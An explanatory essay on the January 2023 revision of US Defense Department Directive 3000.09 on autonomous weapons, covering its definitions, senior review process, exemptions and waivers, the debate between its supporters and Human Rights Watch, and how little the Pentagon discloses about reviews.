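# The January 2023 revision of DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

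## What the directive requires and what changed in 2023

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's internal policy on weapons that can carry out some or all of an attack without a person's help. It sets standards for designing, testing and using such weapons, and it requires three top officials to approve some of them twice before troops receive them. It is an order from the department's leadership to its own staff, not a law that Congress passed. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous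 weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). News reports have often got this wrong, the Congressional Research Service noted in *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of the Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which took effect on November 21, 2012. In May 2017 the department amended it to correct office titles and references and to remove a clause under which the policy could have expired in November 2022. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the full rewrite, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. In June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered a further update within 90 days.

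### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines weapons by who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is still autonomous if an operator monitors it and can override it. If it is designed to let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and lighter rules apply to some of its uses.

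A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The weapon may still automatically search for possible targets and show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. A homing missile that locks on only after launch also qualifies, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely its seeker will find only the chosen targets. A weapon's technical sophistication has little to do with how it is classified. Noah Tan observed in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* in July 2026 that the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

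The 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete set of potential targets, such as one particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this the most significant clarification in the new text because it affects how much freedom a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous.

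Seven kinds of system fall outside the directive altogether:

- cyberspace capabilities
- platforms that carry no weapons, whoever or whatever drives them
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers by hand, for example along a wire or a laser beam
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapons

The directive has omitted cyber capabilities since 2012. The Pentagon explained that other policies already govern them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

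Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must meet general standards. Its design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who order and carry out an attack. Neither version defines that phrase, and critics have attacked the omission. The armed services must test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, train its operators, give them an interface they can readily understand, and have lawyers review it for compliance with domestic and international law.

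### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons need two additional approvals. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

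For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the Pentagon's checkpoint between maturing a technology and developing a weapon from it. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments. Laboratory work and field experiments fall outside both trigger points, so they can go ahead without senior approval. Horowitz confirmed to reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

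At the first stage the three officials verify seven points:

1. The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment, given how planners expect forces to use the weapon.
2. The weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it will break off or get new input from an operator.
3. The design and the concept for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets.
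4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity minimise failures and their consequences.
5. Plans exist for realistic testing, to a standard that matches the harm a mistaken attack or outside interference could do.
6. If the weapon uses AI, plans exist to keep it consistent with the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles and its strategy for responsible AI.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

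Before fielding, the officials look for results where earlier they looked for plans. The seven points are now these:

1. Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, the doctrine and the training allow appropriate human judgment and lawful, careful use.
2. The safety and security features are in place, and so is a monitoring regime to catch changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.
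3. Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
4. Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.
5. Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
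6. Any use of AI will be consistent with the ethical principles and the strategy.
7. Lawyers have completed the full legal review.

The directive gives no numbers for any of these points. Under the 2023 glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not holding fire indefinitely to avoid all risk. The research chief oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive does not state them.

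Four categories skip the senior review and go through the ordinary channels for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or platforms with people in them against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets
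- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some kinds of jamming

The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require staff to document the decision that a weapon belongs in one of these categories. Before 2023, as Scharre put it, there was no box to check, so a weapon could go through the acquisition process without anyone considering whether it needed a review.

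A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review, at both stages, only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. An existing weapon that gains autonomous functions for the first time also needs the review, unless one of the four exemptions applies.

The 2023 directive created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the review process. Its members come from the approving officials' offices, the Pentagon's legal, testing and AI offices, and the Joint Staff. A service that is unsure whether its weapon needs a review can ask the group. Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the group's job is to "put the paper package together" for the officials who decide. The group has no vote in their decision.

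In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior approvals and the seven-point checks. A waiver does not remove the general design and testing standards, which are set out elsewhere in the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

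### Four weapons on the flow chart

A full-page flow chart in the 2023 directive reduces the review rules to four yes-or-no tests. A weapon goes through ordinary acquisition procedures if it meets any one of these conditions: (1) an earlier approval covers it, or its makers intend it only for semi-autonomous use; (2) it is operator-supervised and defends crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attack by materiel; (3) it defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same supervised way; or (4) it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. Any other weapon needs review by senior officials, and if they withhold approval, the Pentagon may not develop or field it.

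A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to stop it is autonomous, because it picks its own targets. It is exempt from senior review because it is operator-supervised, fires at missiles and not at people, and protects a crewed ship against an attack that leaves no time for individual decisions. It would lose the exemption if the sailor had no means of stopping it or if it were designed to fire at swimmers.

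A drone that strikes only the tank an operator has picked is semi-autonomous, even if it flies the last kilometres and homes in by itself. It is also exempt from the review, provided it has no mode in which its makers intend it to choose targets itself. Capability alone does not determine how a drone is classified. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, Tan wrote in Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each engagement. By Tan's account, such a drone operates as a semi-autonomous weapon because someone chose to use it that way.

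Now suppose the operator sends the drone to find a tank of a particular model. The operator has chosen only a class of target, which the glossary expressly excludes from "specific target group", and the drone chooses the individual tank, so it is autonomous. No exemption applies because the drone uses lethal force offensively. Adding an operator with a stop button would not change this, because the exemptions for supervised lethal weapons cover only defence. The directive does not forbid the drone, but the three officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

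In Tan's own example, which is harder, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch this looks semi-autonomous, since one formation is the glossary's example of a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan considers it uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, and thinks that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order.

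One can argue that the operator selected those tanks and that they are the same tanks wherever they have gone. This works only if the drones can tell them from other tanks nearby. If the drones cannot, they are in practice hunting for any tank of that type, as in the previous case, but within a limited area. The flow chart is of limited help because officials apply it years earlier, when someone proposes the swarm for development or fielding. At that stage, they can examine what the designers intend the swarm to do when a formation breaks up. A swarm that turns back or asks its operator for a new decision easily fits the semi-autonomous category. One designed to keep searching probably needs senior review, though the text does not settle how tightly bounded a target group must be.

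### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

The Pentagon presented the rewrite as routine. Its rules oblige it to reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years, and Horowitz said, as Breaking Defense reported, that the timing "was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy". He called the result "not a major policy change" and gave clearer language as one of its aims. The official announcement, Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, also cited changes in the department and in the world, and Hicks spoke of "dramatic advances in technology". The main differences between the two texts are these:

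| Matter | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the controls | "human operator" | "operator" |
| Approving officials | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | Under Secretary for Policy and Vice Chairman at both stages; research chief before development, acquisition chief before fielding |
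| Points to verify | five before development, six before fielding | seven at each stage |
| Supervised defence of crewed sites and platforms | exempt if the weapon is on the spot | also exempt if it works over a network from elsewhere |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | needs senior review | exempt, against materiel only |
| Modified versions of approved weapons | no specific rule | new review if substantially different |
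| Limits on an engagement | time | time, geographic area and other constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "ensure" that weapons work as expected | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Waiver | the three approving officials may request it; it cannot cover the legal review | any one of four officials may request it; no exception for the legal review |
| AI Ethical Principles, working group, flow chart | absent | added |
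| Length | 15 pages | 24 pages |

Some of these changes are administrative or editorial. Removing the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon caused a dispute but did not change the definition's meaning, because both the 2012 and 2023 glossaries define an operator as a person. Phrases about onboard personnel and remote operation replaced "manned" and "unmanned". An official said at a briefing attended by Human Rights Watch that "shall" became "will" because the department's style guide rules out "shall". The list of Under Secretaries changed because a 2018 reorganisation split the acquisition office in two. Replacing the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the Vice Chairman moves the military's approval down one rank but does not change the number of approvals.

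Other changes tighten the rules. On Scharre's reading, the geographic limit means that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and space, although the commander's intentions still set the bounds. The check on risks to non-targets, the re-review of modified weapons and the monitoring of weapons after fielding are new. The AI Ethical Principles, which the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, require among other things that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Before 2023 it was unclear how those principles related to the directive.

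The 2023 revision, however, widened the exemptions from review. Under the 2012 directive, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt only at a crewed installation or aboard a crewed platform, where, as Scharre observed, someone nearby could shut it down by hand. Now it can be exempt even when its supervisor is far away. Breaking Defense noted that this could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but that a remote launcher could also kill people by firing in error.

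The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader because it doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". On his reading, a robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, wander near enemy tanks and fight them. Operators must still supervise the weapon, but the text doesn't limit how close to the enemy the defended vehicle may go.

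The 2023 directive also changed the definition of "unintended engagement", replacing force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target with force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worried that this leaves out harm to civilians who were never the target, but that seems overstated because both definitions also include unacceptable collateral damage.

The 2023 revision also removed a safeguard that drew less notice. Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could never cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all these weapons. An urgent waiver can now remove the senior officials' duty to confirm that the legal review is complete.

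Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications was also not allowed to select and attack targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 directive has no equivalent rule. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review. A drone that might do so by malfunction is covered only by the general duty to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications.

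## Whether the revision was adequate: supporters and critics

Supporters and critics agree that the 2023 directive does not ban any weapons, keeps most of the 2012 policy and makes the senior review easier to follow. They disagree about whether a clearer procedure was what the policy needed.

### The case for the revision

Two of the directive's main defenders are Paul Scharre, who helped write the 2012 text, and Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 one. Lauren Kahn, who researches military technology, and Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, analysed the directive from outside.

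Supporters start from the claim that people had misread the 2012 directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) wrote that advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many insiders believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. Allen had documented the insiders' mistake a year before the revision, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In 2021 a colonel at the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. The general in charge of Army Futures Command said much the same about lethal force against people. No such rule existed, and Allen pointed out that the colonel thought the policy prohibited uses of autonomy that it expressly exempted from senior review.

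Horowitz's picture of the outsiders is too simple, because some of them made the same mistake as the colonel. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, gave the example of Human Rights Watch, which described the 2012 directive as the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, wrote in *New US policy* that the directive required a human always to be "in-the-loop" for lethal decisions. Kahn added that some Pentagon leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barricade.

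Clarifying the directive was the right fix if its main fault was that it confused people. Allen saw no need for a broad rewrite. He wanted the Pentagon to publish a diagram showing which weapons need review, and to explain whether every retraining of a machine-learning model would restart a weapon's review. The 2023 directive addresses both requests with a flow chart and a rule on modified weapons. According to Scharre, the old text described a review but did not explain how to begin one or whom to ask. Under the new text, requests go to the Under Secretary for Policy.

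The revision did not fully succeed by its supporters' own standard. Horowitz wrote in May 2025 that three myths about the directive had persisted after the revision: that it prohibits some autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop, and that it restricts research and prototypes. He thought these myths were slowing the adoption of weapons that the military would need in a Pacific war without reliable communications.

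Supporters also argue that testing and legal review guard against accidents. Scharre welcomed the rules on monitoring weapons after fielding because AI systems can be brittle, meaning they may fail when conditions change. Past accidents give some support to this concern for the whole life of a weapon. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for UN talks, drew on studies of Patriot missile batteries that had shot down friendly aircraft. It concluded that such failures often come from operator error, and that better training and adherence to procedure could prevent them. However, the Patriot was already in service when those accidents happened, so a requirement to test and train reduces the risk without removing it. Horowitz accepts that some accidents are inevitable.

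Critics noticed the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence". No test programme could ensure that a weapon will work as expected, so the new wording is more realistic, but it also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light, since they now know which criteria they must satisfy. "It makes it easier," he said. Scharre agreed that the new text supplies the mechanics for carrying out reviews. People worried mainly about falling behind Russia and China will see the clearer procedure as a merit.

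### The case against it

In February 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a joint review that called the directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons. In its summary, the clinic added that the directive could facilitate the development of these weapons instead of adequately controlling it. Klare made the same observation but judged it the opposite way, and the review cites an email from Klare for it.

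The review names ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Human Rights Watch and IHRC had already made an ethical argument in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). They argued that people should make life-and-death decisions because they have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. They thought a fully autonomous weapon would struggle to do this however much data it could process, because such judgment takes more than numerical analysis of past attacks.

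Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for complying with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, and objects that the directive does not specify how much judgment is needed.

On accountability, the two organisations want the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs one. Noah Tan wrote in Just Security that if the drone swarm in his example breaks the laws of war while hunting for the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

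The security concern is proliferation. The directive allows sales and transfers abroad under existing procedures, and Human Rights Watch warned that the United States would lose exclusive control over any weapon it exported. The Under Secretary for Policy must approve the Pentagon's position on such sales, which lets officials refuse a particular buyer but does not address the spread of the technology among the many states already investing in it.

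Though largely critical, the review welcomed the geographic limits on engagements and said that several requirements, if properly applied, could help keep people involved. It called for prohibitions alongside them.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign, an international coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded in 2012, does not appear to have issued a statement on the 2023 directive, but its founding coordinator, Mary Wareham, told Breaking Defense, "It's not a policy of self-restraint." She said the directive facilitates American development of autonomous weapons as long as that development follows existing legal rules and ethical principles.

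The campaign was harsher about the Political Declaration, a set of voluntary commitments on military AI that the United States had just put forward in The Hague. On February 16, 2023, the campaign's Ousman Noor called it the most backwards position seen from any state in years. His criticism also circulates as the campaign's view of the directive, and a Gizmodo headline applied it to "the Pentagon's directive."

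### Nothing is prohibited

Human Rights Watch and the clinic want to ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. The 2023 directive lets the Pentagon build either kind if senior officials approve.

Horowitz replies that the law already contains a prohibition, because a weapon that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law would fail the legal review. He also thinks that a weapon for attacking ships or aircraft would have a much better chance of being shown to work than one that must decide whether a particular person is a combatant. The United States argued in 2018 that a weapon that would be indiscriminate if built with the technology of the time might protect civilians better than the alternatives if built with later technology. On that view, developing it is likely to be more ethical than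 refraining.

These replies address unlawful and inaccurate weapons, but the ethical objection also applies to a weapon that strikes only lawful targets and never misses, because a machine would still decide who dies. Horowitz's remark about combatants describes current technology and the views of current leaders, and nothing in the directive would bind future leaders to it.

He also writes that the directive's requirements combine what every weapon must already satisfy, which concedes more than he may intend. Mark Gubrud (2015), an arms-control advocate writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had called the criteria of the 2012 text "unremarkable in substance". If someone who helped write the policy and one of its sharpest critics are both right, the senior review mainly adds signatures. Allen thought those signatures very hard to get and called the process "incredibly rigorous",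 whereas Horowitz calls it a simple checklist. Both descriptions could be true, since a busy under secretary may demand a great deal of evidence for an ordinary requirement. But even a demanding review is not a prohibition, and whether the lack of one is a defect depends on whether some lawful attacks should be off limits to machines, which the supporters' replies do not settle.

### Human judgment or human control

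Human Rights Watch objects that the directive never explains which level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides.

The United States has answered this mostly at the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. According to Tan, the American delegation described the standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with a weapon's operating environment. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reported on the 2016 meeting, found it unclear where the United States would draw the boundary for an individual attack. The 2018 working paper called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

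Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) called on states to retain it over target selection and every individual attack. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, the US delegation's opening statement that year, Meier (2016) called the phrase subjective. He preferred to speak of judgment because people shape what a weapon does throughout its development and use, as well as at the moment of attack. The delegation later argued in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) that international humanitarian law contains no requirement for "human control" as such.

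The 2018 paper contains the best argument for separating control from judgment. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment, reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strike the machine recommends. Taking control away can also serve human intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

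Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. He illustrates the American standard with several cases. When too many missiles approach a ship for a person to track, the operator of its Phalanx gun switches the gun to an automatic mode. A future air-to-air missile might use AI to find its target where communications are jammed. Nobody could recall it, but a commander would have authorised the attack and an operator would have launched the missile. In a harder case, uncrewed aircraft are ordered to attack enemy bombers and choose when to fire. Horowitz says the human judgment comes from the commander, who authorises the mission and answers for the result.

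The button example refutes any idea of control that considers only who holds the switch, but not Human Rights Watch's version, which covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The American side has a stronger argument when it doubts that the rival phrase would be clearer, and Tan finds the two phrases equally ambiguous.

Flexibility is a reason not to set a single level of human judgment for all weapons, but it does not explain why the directive sets no minimum. Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, outlined one in a statement (CNAS, 2016). It said that people need enough information about the weapon, the targets and the context, enough time to decide that an attack is lawful, and the ability to determine when engagements should stop. It did not require real-time supervision. The 2023 directive includes parts of this minimum, such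 as limits on time and area and controls that trained operators can understand, but does not use them to define "appropriate". In Horowitz's examples, an informed commander's authorisation is always enough. He comes closest to a limit with an autonomous tank, which he expects would need much more oversight because ground combat is so varied.

At more recent CCW talks, several states have pressed for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. That phrase reflects the American point about context but keeps the word "control", which the United States dislikes. The United States held to its own wording.

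Human Rights Watch objected that the Pentagon's 2023 revision had deleted a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told the group that the word "control" had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The new text still requires safeguards against unauthorized parties who interfere with a weapon, so the deletion did not remove that protection.

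The other complaint is about the review before development, which now examines human judgment in the "envisioned" planning and use of a weapon. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, warns that forces may later use the weapon in ways nobody envisioned. Scharre approves of the phrase because how forces use a weapon affects its safety and even its lawfulness. The new review for modified weapons partly addresses the article's concern but does not cover an unmodified weapon that a commander takes somewhere new.

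### The missing word "human"

Scharre saw no substantive change when the revision replaced "a human operator" with "an operator". He joked that there was no need to worry about "bots controlling bots", because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The CEBRI article disputes this. It points out that in law a "person" can be a company as well as a human being, and that a US wiretapping statute defines the word to include corporations. AI has no legal personality in the United States, but a company can make decisions through AI. A human might therefore switch on a company's AI system, which would then activate the weapon. The article argues that the requirement of human judgment would not prevent this, because the human who switched on the system could satisfy it. It also notes that draft rules the United States and five allies submitted to the CCW in March 2023 refer to "human operators",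 and infers that an "operator" without the adjective might not be human.

If that reading were right, the directive would have a serious gap. A company's targeting software could select targets as the "operator", so an autonomous weapon would count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review.

Scharre has the stronger argument. The 2012 glossary had the same definition, so the adjective was redundant from the start. The directive requires the services to train operators and give them displays they can readily understand, which makes sense for people but not for corporations. Unlike the wiretapping statute, the directive does not expressly list companies. Even the revision's harshest critics read the word as Scharre does. Human Rights Watch drew attention to the glossary's definition, and the Harvard clinic inserted "[person]" after "operator" when it quoted the text. Writing "a human being"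 in the glossary would end the argument with no drawback.

### Semi-autonomous weapons

Gubrud objected to the 2012 text on the grounds that the review misses the weapons that matter most. A person must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and Gubrud asked whether an operator could do this by specifying a target's name, type, location or behaviour and then sending the weapon to search for it.

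Gubrud's main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. Its maker's promotional video showed it steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and picking out one ship, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous. Yet a missile that must tell a cruiser from a passenger ship compares sensor readings with a database and attacks when the match is good enough. Designers cannot require a certain match, because the missile would then never attack. Gubrud concluded that the machine makes a fatal decision, whatever its operator intended, and that any weapon that operates without further human intervention should count as autonomous.

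Scharre and Horowitz replied that the definition should depend on the decision a human makes. They argued that if weapons such as a Nazi-era torpedo that homed in on the noise of ships' propellers are autonomous, the whole debate is unwarranted. The United States defended the same approach to the United Nations in 2024, saying that technical criteria could soon become obsolete and that the law concerns how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do.

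The 2023 revision answers part of Gubrud's question. Its new definition of "specific target group" rules out selecting targets by type alone. The review of existing weapons that gain autonomous functions also addresses his fear that engineers could easily make a nearly autonomous weapon fully autonomous.

His point about machine decisions still holds. Even when an operator has chosen one ship, software must recognise it among others, and a mistake kills the wrong people just as it would if the software had chosen the target itself. General testing standards and legal review still apply to such a missile, which is exempt only from review by the three senior officials because of what its makers intend it to do.

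### Waivers and rewrites

Scharre himself describes the waiver for urgent military need as an escape clause. Human Rights Watch objects that the waiver could exempt even a weapon that targets people from the senior review. But a waiver leaves the general testing standards in force, and Congress must now be notified of it. This notice provides some of the transparency that Human Rights Watch asked for in 2023, although the public may learn nothing and lawmakers gain no power to block a waiver.

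Finally, critics object that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, which is one reason Human Rights Watch wants rules in national law. Horowitz acknowledged in 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace the directive, and a year later the White House ordered the latest update. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The fiscal year 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires Congress to approve a change.

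The United States has argued at the CCW that technology moves too fast for fixed international standards, and the same reasoning supports a policy that officials can revise. This is a good reason to keep test methods and technical thresholds out of statute, but a weaker reason to keep out the senior review, since Congress could require the approvals and still let the Pentagon update the technical details.

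## Whether the review constrains the Pentagon in practice

The senior review constrains the Pentagon only if officials sometimes reject weapons submitted for review or demand changes to them, or if the prospect of review changes what people propose. The Pentagon has told the public very little about whether either happens. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

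### The public record from 2019 to 2023

The oldest and most informative official statement dates from March 2019, more than six years after the 2012 directive took effect. A Pentagon spokesperson said then that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

A weapon is required to go through the review only if somebody decides that it needs one. Under the 2012 directive nobody had to record that decision, and many insiders believed that the policy banned autonomous weapons outright. Perhaps the Pentagon had no weapon in formal development that needed the review. Perhaps programme managers avoided designs that would have triggered it, in which case the policy constrained them heavily without any review taking place. Or perhaps nobody asked whether a weapon needed the review,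 in which case the policy did not constrain them.

After the revision, officials disclosed even less. On January 30, 2023, five days after the new directive took effect, they told civil society groups they could not comment on individual weapons. Michael Horowitz gave DefenseScoop the same answer that summer, though he said conversations about different systems were always going on. In August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said the department had started the review process and was putting the new rules into practice, but could say little more because the matter was "not unclassified". A spokesperson again declined to discuss particular weapons in September. When DefenseScoop later asked whether silence was now official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason.

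In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who had approved the new directive seven months earlier, launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years and counter China's larger forces. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected the programme to speed up hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including in weapons. He found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Officials told him that humans would always be in control, but outside experts thought that faster data processing and communication between machines would push people into supervisory roles, especially with swarms. A spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully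 autonomous lethal weapon.

The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* treated Replicator as a plan for thousands of autonomous weapons. Hicks objected that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and she had a point under the directive's definitions. The Pentagon could have fielded a fleet of Replicator drones without senior review, as long as they carried no weapons or left the choice of targets to an operator.

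### What the silence could mean

Perhaps no weapon has needed the review. The exemptions are broad, and laboratory work and field experiments do not trigger it. In its March 2026 primer, the Congressional Research Service wrote that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development and that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed any. If no weapon has needed the review, its effect depends on how people handle weapons near the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous. A manager who wants to avoid the extra approvals can design the weapon so that an operator actually chooses its targets, which most critics would welcome. The manager can also describe a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous and hope nobody disagrees.

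The Deputy Secretary may instead have waived some reviews for urgent military need. There is no public evidence of a waiver, but the directive does not require anyone to publish waivers, so this is only weak evidence that none was granted.

Officials may also have held reviews and kept them secret. The expert's remark of August 2023 is the best evidence for this, though starting the process could have meant only convening the new working group. An obvious reason for secrecy, though not one the spokesperson gave, is that an enemy who knew what a weapon looks for and when it breaks off an attack could plan around it. This would justify withholding a weapon's details, but hardly the number of weapons reviewed. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons officials approved, refused or exempted by waiver each year without naming any of them, as it in effect did in 2019 when it reported a count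 of zero.

These explanations can all be true of different weapons. Even a published count of refusals would understate the review's effect, because a demanding review also leads sponsors to fix or withdraw weak proposals before they reach the officials. A count of approvals would be harder to interpret. Ten approvals and no refusals could mean that the programmes were well prepared or that officials approved them with little scrutiny, and telling which would require the test results and the conditions attached to the approvals.

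### What Congress learns

Lawmakers could learn which explanation of the silence is correct through three reporting duties that Congress has added since the revision. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 251 of the fiscal 2024 defence act requires notice of changes to the directive, section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report, and section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers. The service's primer describes the annual report as going to the congressional defence committees and cites no published edition. Human Rights Watch's demand for transparent reviews has so far produced more disclosure to Congress but no visible public record.

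The duties also provide little oversight of how the services classify weapons as autonomous or semi-autonomous. According to the primer, the annual report covers lethal autonomous weapons. If a service classifies a borderline missile as semi-autonomous, the missile need not appear in the report, and there is no senior review to waive. The records that staff must now keep of these decisions would be the best place to look for weapons that avoided review through a generous classification, but by the Congressional Research Service's account, none of the three duties requires the Pentagon to hand those records over.

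### Vendors and "any lawful use"

The Trump administration began to change the Pentagon's AI policies more broadly in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Liang took the order to imply that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

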